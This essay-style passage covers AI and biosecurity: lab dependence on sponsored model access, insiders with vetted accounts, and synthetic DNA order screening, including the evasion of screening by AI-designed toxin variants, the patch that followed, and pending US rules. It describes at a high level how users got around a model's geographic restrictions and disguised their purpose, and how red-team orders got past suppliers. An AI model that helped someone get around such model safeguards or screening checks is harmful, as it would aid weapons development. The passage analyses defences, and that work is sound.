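Credits can also create dependence. A laboratory that gets a model free will write software around it, train staff to use it and check that the results are reliable. When the credits run out, the laboratory has to pay whatever the supplier then charges or repeat much of that work with another model. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for universities in October. The access lasts at most 12 months, with up to 30 accounts per laboratory, according to the Russian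 article *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). Research often takes longer than a year, so a laboratory could come to depend on the model and lose free access before its project is finished.

The supplier can also change the product, as OpenAI did when GPT-Rosalind became more likely to refuse.

Another risk is that users can lose access to a model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Two weeks later the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*).

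A British outbreak-detection system built on either model would have stopped working that day. The government was concerned about hacking, so biologists could have lost their tools over a fault unrelated to biology. This seems a stronger reason than the price of credits for the new lab to worry about dependence.

The best argument for accepting AI developers' help is that defenders need the strongest tools. OpenAI expects advanced biological capabilities to spread and wants trusted partners to build defences before less responsible people can use similar models for harm. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that no company can deal with such threats alone.

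A university group or a small nonprofit probably could not afford these tools otherwise, but that argument is less convincing for a government that found hundreds of millions of pounds for AI in a single week. Money also isn't the only obstacle, because the public cannot buy GPT-Rosalind-6 and only OpenAI can provide it. A laboratory that declined access would be left with a public model that refuses nearly three in ten of the Gryphon questions.

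On balance the lab is right to take the credits, as long as it can keep working if it loses any one supplier. Having several AI companies as partners will help if its staff actually build systems that can switch between models. The lab should also ask for notice before a supplier withdraws or changes a model, and keep an open-weight model ready for emergencies. Nobody can withdraw such a model, which is dangerous when an attacker has it but would be useful to a public-health laboratory during an outbreak.

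### When an approved user is the threat

Vetting reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but those who remain are more skilled than average. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million would use a model to attempt an attack. OpenAI says more than 900 million people use its products each week, so giving all of them an unrestricted model would reach about 900 potential attackers. Giving it to 10,000 approved scientists would reach 0.01 on average. Even if a scientist were 100 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successful attacks would be 900 times smaller.

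This assumes that approved scientists are no more likely than anyone else to want to do harm. But an attacker who knows which institutions have the strongest model has a reason to join one, steal an employee's password or set up a plausible company. Nine such people among the 10,000 would cancel the whole advantage. Strictly vetting institutions therefore does limited good if they are careless about who gets an account.

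There seems to be no public case of someone misusing vetted access to a biology model. In the closest case, the users apparently had no special access. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, describes users who got around geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked them without knowing whether they intended harm.

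Such cases are hard to judge. Anthropic, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, says sophisticated users exploit the dual-use nature of biology to keep "a kind of 'plausible deniability'", and their conversations may look harmless until someone considers them together. A vetted insider would have an even better excuse, since the institution has already vouched for the work. According to the broadcaster KEYT, Anthropic also expects that, from how people use models, AI companies will see threats that governments cannot. Governments will therefore depend on companies to report suspicious behaviour by approved customers, even important ones.

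Developers can limit the damage by giving each project only the access it needs. Jaime Yassif of NTI argues that access to sensitive biological data should be tiered by risk, with stronger security for the more dangerous tiers. The same approach would suit AI models. Someone modeling the effect of school closures doesn't need help with virology experiments, so refusing that help wouldn't hinder the project.

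RAND researchers argue that no single safeguard will stop people from using AI to develop weapons, Hindustan Times reports. They would combine limits on access with checks on materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Limits on access alone, for example, would not stop an insider who has been approved to use a model.

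## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders can still work after every safeguard on an AI model has failed. Biologists who need custom DNA often send the sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. The company can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer got the sequence from a chatbot, a specialised biology model or a journal.

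Screening DNA orders is attractive because safeguards on AI models are uneven, as SecureBio's refusal test showed. People can also undo some safeguards after a model is released. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. But Chan and colleagues describe a study in which other researchers gave the model some of the missing ability by training it further.

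Screening covers only some routes to harm. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without having it made from scratch. In a threat model, screening lowers an attacker's chance of passing one stage, and only if the attacker needs a supplier.

### How a company checks an order

Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software checks both the DNA itself and the protein it would produce. The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose makes sense. If something looks wrong, a person reviews the order and decides whether to fill, delay or reject it.

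The customer check matters because people often have legitimate reasons to order worrying sequences. A vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus, and a company that refused every order matching a dangerous sequence would lose the customers who do the most for biodefense.

Several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members screen orders voluntarily. The nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers an open-source screening tool, so small companies now have less reason to cite cost for not screening.

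Voluntary screening did very badly in at least one test. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a red-team study in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory placed orders that should have raised questions. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 consortium members and 24 of the 25 non-members. The study tested a particular kind of order, so it doesn't give a general failure rate, but it does show that consortium membership didn't guarantee that a supplier would catch such an order.

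### A weakness and its repair

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for an October workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. He, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the institute's director, David Baker, tested whether four synthesis companies would recognise AI-designed variants of a known toxin. Almost all the variants passed screening, The Tech (2025) reported. The screening software looked for resemblance to known threats, but AI could design proteins that were less similar and might do the same harm.

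Wittmann and Horvitz wrote a technical report dated 27 October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought a copy to a workshop and told them they probably didn't want to distribute the report.

The fault was in software that many companies were using, so Microsoft's researchers worked with synthesis companies, makers of screening software and IBBIS to repair it. They roughly followed the practice computer-security researchers use for a serious bug, which is to tell the people responsible for the software in confidence and give them time to fix it before making the details public.

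The group then ran a larger test of several screening tools, and thousands of variants got through. Some tools did much better than others. The companies wrote and deployed patches during the project, and the group retested the tools.

*Science* published the results as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the first report. The researchers put the sensitive data under controlled access, which lets other specialists check the work without giving everyone the means to repeat it.

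*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the repair, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures had judged more likely to keep the original protein's function. This is a big improvement on the near-total failure of 2023, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the first test was smaller and the 97% excludes the variants that seemed less likely to work.

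The average is also a poor guide to how well the worst tool performs. If three of four tools caught everything and the fourth caught only 88%, the average would still be 97%. The weakest tool in use matters more than the average because customers choose their own supplier.

The repaired tools still missed 3% of these variants. The variants were computer predictions, and the trade publication GlobalSpec notes that it is unclear how the proteins would perform in the real world. Some of the missed variants might therefore be harmless, as might some of the 97% that the tools caught. Making the proteins would settle the question, but it would also mean producing possible toxins.

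A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four repaired tools on much shorter, harder-to-detect stretches of DNA. Two robustly detected stretches as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. This exceeded the standard in the US government's framework at the time.

### Beyond resemblance

Such a patch may not last. Integrated DNA Technologies, one of the synthesis companies in the project, concluded that the industry has to keep checking its tools against new AI designs. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent tested on SecureBio's ABC-Bench beat the median expert at a computer task about evading screening.

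Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that the current capabilities of AI agents may leave many screening protocols inadequate without further patches. They work at Sentinel Bio, one of the funders of the Active Site trial. They accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would put less effort into it. This concession is notable because Tessa Alexanian spent years building an open-source screening tool and co-wrote the *Science* paper.

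A more ambitious approach would predict what a sequence does, regardless of its similarity to known sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible for proteins because physics and chemistry allow only a small fraction of possible sequences to function, and software could learn those constraints. The paper proposes starting with toxins, the most tractable case, and moving later to more complex ways of causing disease. This approach is still a research programme, and suppliers will need their existing tools for some time.

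Google DeepMind is adapting its SynthID system, which puts a hidden, machine-readable mark in AI-generated text and images, to identify AI-designed sequences. It suggests that such a mark could help synthesis companies screen for risky ones. It doesn't seem to have published any results for biology yet.

Even a reliable watermark would show where a sequence came from, not whether it is dangerous. A harmless enzyme designed with a participating model would carry the mark, and the genome of a natural pathogen would not. The mark would also have to leave the molecule working. Swapping a word for a synonym rarely damages a sentence, but a small change can stop a protein from functioning.

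The larger limitation is that other developers would have to adopt the system. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Developers cannot make people who run their own copies of these tools keep a watermark in the output. A watermark could still help a human reviewer who already had doubts about a customer, or an investigator tracing an order, but its absence would not show that an order is safe.

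### The appeal to Congress

On 3 June 2026, the heads of several competing AI companies published a letter in favour of compulsory screening. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Leaders of the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed too, as did former defence and biosecurity officials and many biologists.

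The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) asks Congress to require screening, in its current session, for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. Suppliers would have to check sequences, verify customers and keep records of what they sold. The text particularly emphasizes records because investigators could use them to trace a threat that had passed the first check. The signatories also urge states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

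The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. This helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, could sign alongside Altman. The headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) was less careful, describing the signatories as warning that AI makes it "too easy" to create bioweapons.

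Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers. A summary by PolicyRisk lists audits and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a narrower bipartisan bill in the House from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan.

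Later in June, Senator Jon Ossoff cited both the open letter and the *Science* paper when he asked the White House what had happened to its own overdue rules. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) pointed out that the president had ordered new rules within 90 days, and that more than 400 days had passed since then.

By mid-November Congress had not passed a screening law. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on the sponsors to merge the Senate and House bills, aiming to pass a law early in the next Congress. The current bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

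### The rules in force

US guidance on screening began in 2010 as voluntary best practice. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. It takes effect in stages, the last in October 2027.

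Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST, CAISI's parent body, has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

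NIST will set the standards and run red-team tests of both the software and the suppliers. Previously, the government accepted suppliers' own statements that they complied. This may be the most important change, given how 36 of 38 suppliers behaved in the earlier study. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

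NIST may struggle to do all this. Its duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford who welcomes the policy, told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and uncertain funding. NIST also runs CAISI on a small budget.

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission included compulsory screening in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* describes the British, American, EU and New Zealand measures as commendable but too focused on lists of known pathogens. That criticism is fair in the long run, but in the short run a government is unlikely to get suppliers to catch unknown pathogens if it cannot get them to catch known ones.

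### Suppliers and machines outside the rules

The US policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both these customers and ones the policy covers may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes the policy will push companies to do so. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and NTI notes that responsible companies already have to compete with those that skip it.

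Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In the red-team study, only two of 38 suppliers, or about 5%, held back an order. Even if 90% of suppliers caught dangerous orders, which would stop nine in ten attempts to buy from a supplier picked at random, someone who knew which suppliers were careless would still succeed.

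For this reason Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. The US policy makes that harder, because researchers need to know which suppliers the government has certified, and anyone can then work out which ones it hasn't. A law binding every supplier would largely remove this problem, which seems a better argument for legislation than the general appeal to consistency.

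Desktop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. The new policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall objects that this applies only to new machines, not the many that laboratories already own. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back older machines or offer trade-ins. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

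Esvelt also thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves too much unchecked. The follow-up test of the repaired tools suggests that screening at 50 nucleotides is practical, but it doesn't show that the software would be as reliable below that length. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on shorter sequences.

Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, so an American customer with bad intentions could order from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that requiring foreign companies to meet American standards if they want American customers could spread screening without a treaty. This should work for large exporters, but a small company that sells only in its own country would have no reason to change. ChinaTalk proposes putting screening on the agenda of the US-China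 talks on AI, because neither country has a strong reason to oppose it and each could verify it fairly easily.

Screening still helps despite these gaps. Each supplier that screens leaves an attacker with fewer places to buy, and each enquiry the attacker makes to a stranger is another chance of detection. But the gaps limit how far an AI developer can rely on screening when deciding whether to release a model.

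### Rules for somebody else

Under the June letter's proposal, DNA makers would screen orders, keep the records and pay any fines. AI developers, whose products prompted the urgency, would have no new obligations. ChinaTalk presents this as an advantage because screening "imposes little cost on AI development itself". A critic could equally argue that the AI companies signed the letter for that reason.

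One reply is that the companies that would bear the cost also asked for the law. James Diggans, Twist Bioscience's vice-president for biosecurity, chairs the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, helped with the Microsoft repair and signed the letter. But established suppliers already pay for screening, so a universal rule would cost them relatively little while raising costs for cheaper competitors. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks of screening policy. Independent testing by NIST would reduce that risk if NIST has enough money to do it.

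The motive for supporting screening doesn't affect whether it works. Biologists and governments saw the need for it long before chatbots, and it would still be worth having if AI progress stopped. Besides signing a letter, Microsoft's researchers found a fault in other companies' software and spent two years helping to repair it.

AI developers' support for a rule on DNA makers is poor evidence that they would accept an equally strict rule for themselves. They could offer better evidence by paying for regular tests of screening software against their newest models before releasing those models, with NIST choosing the tests and publishing the overall results.
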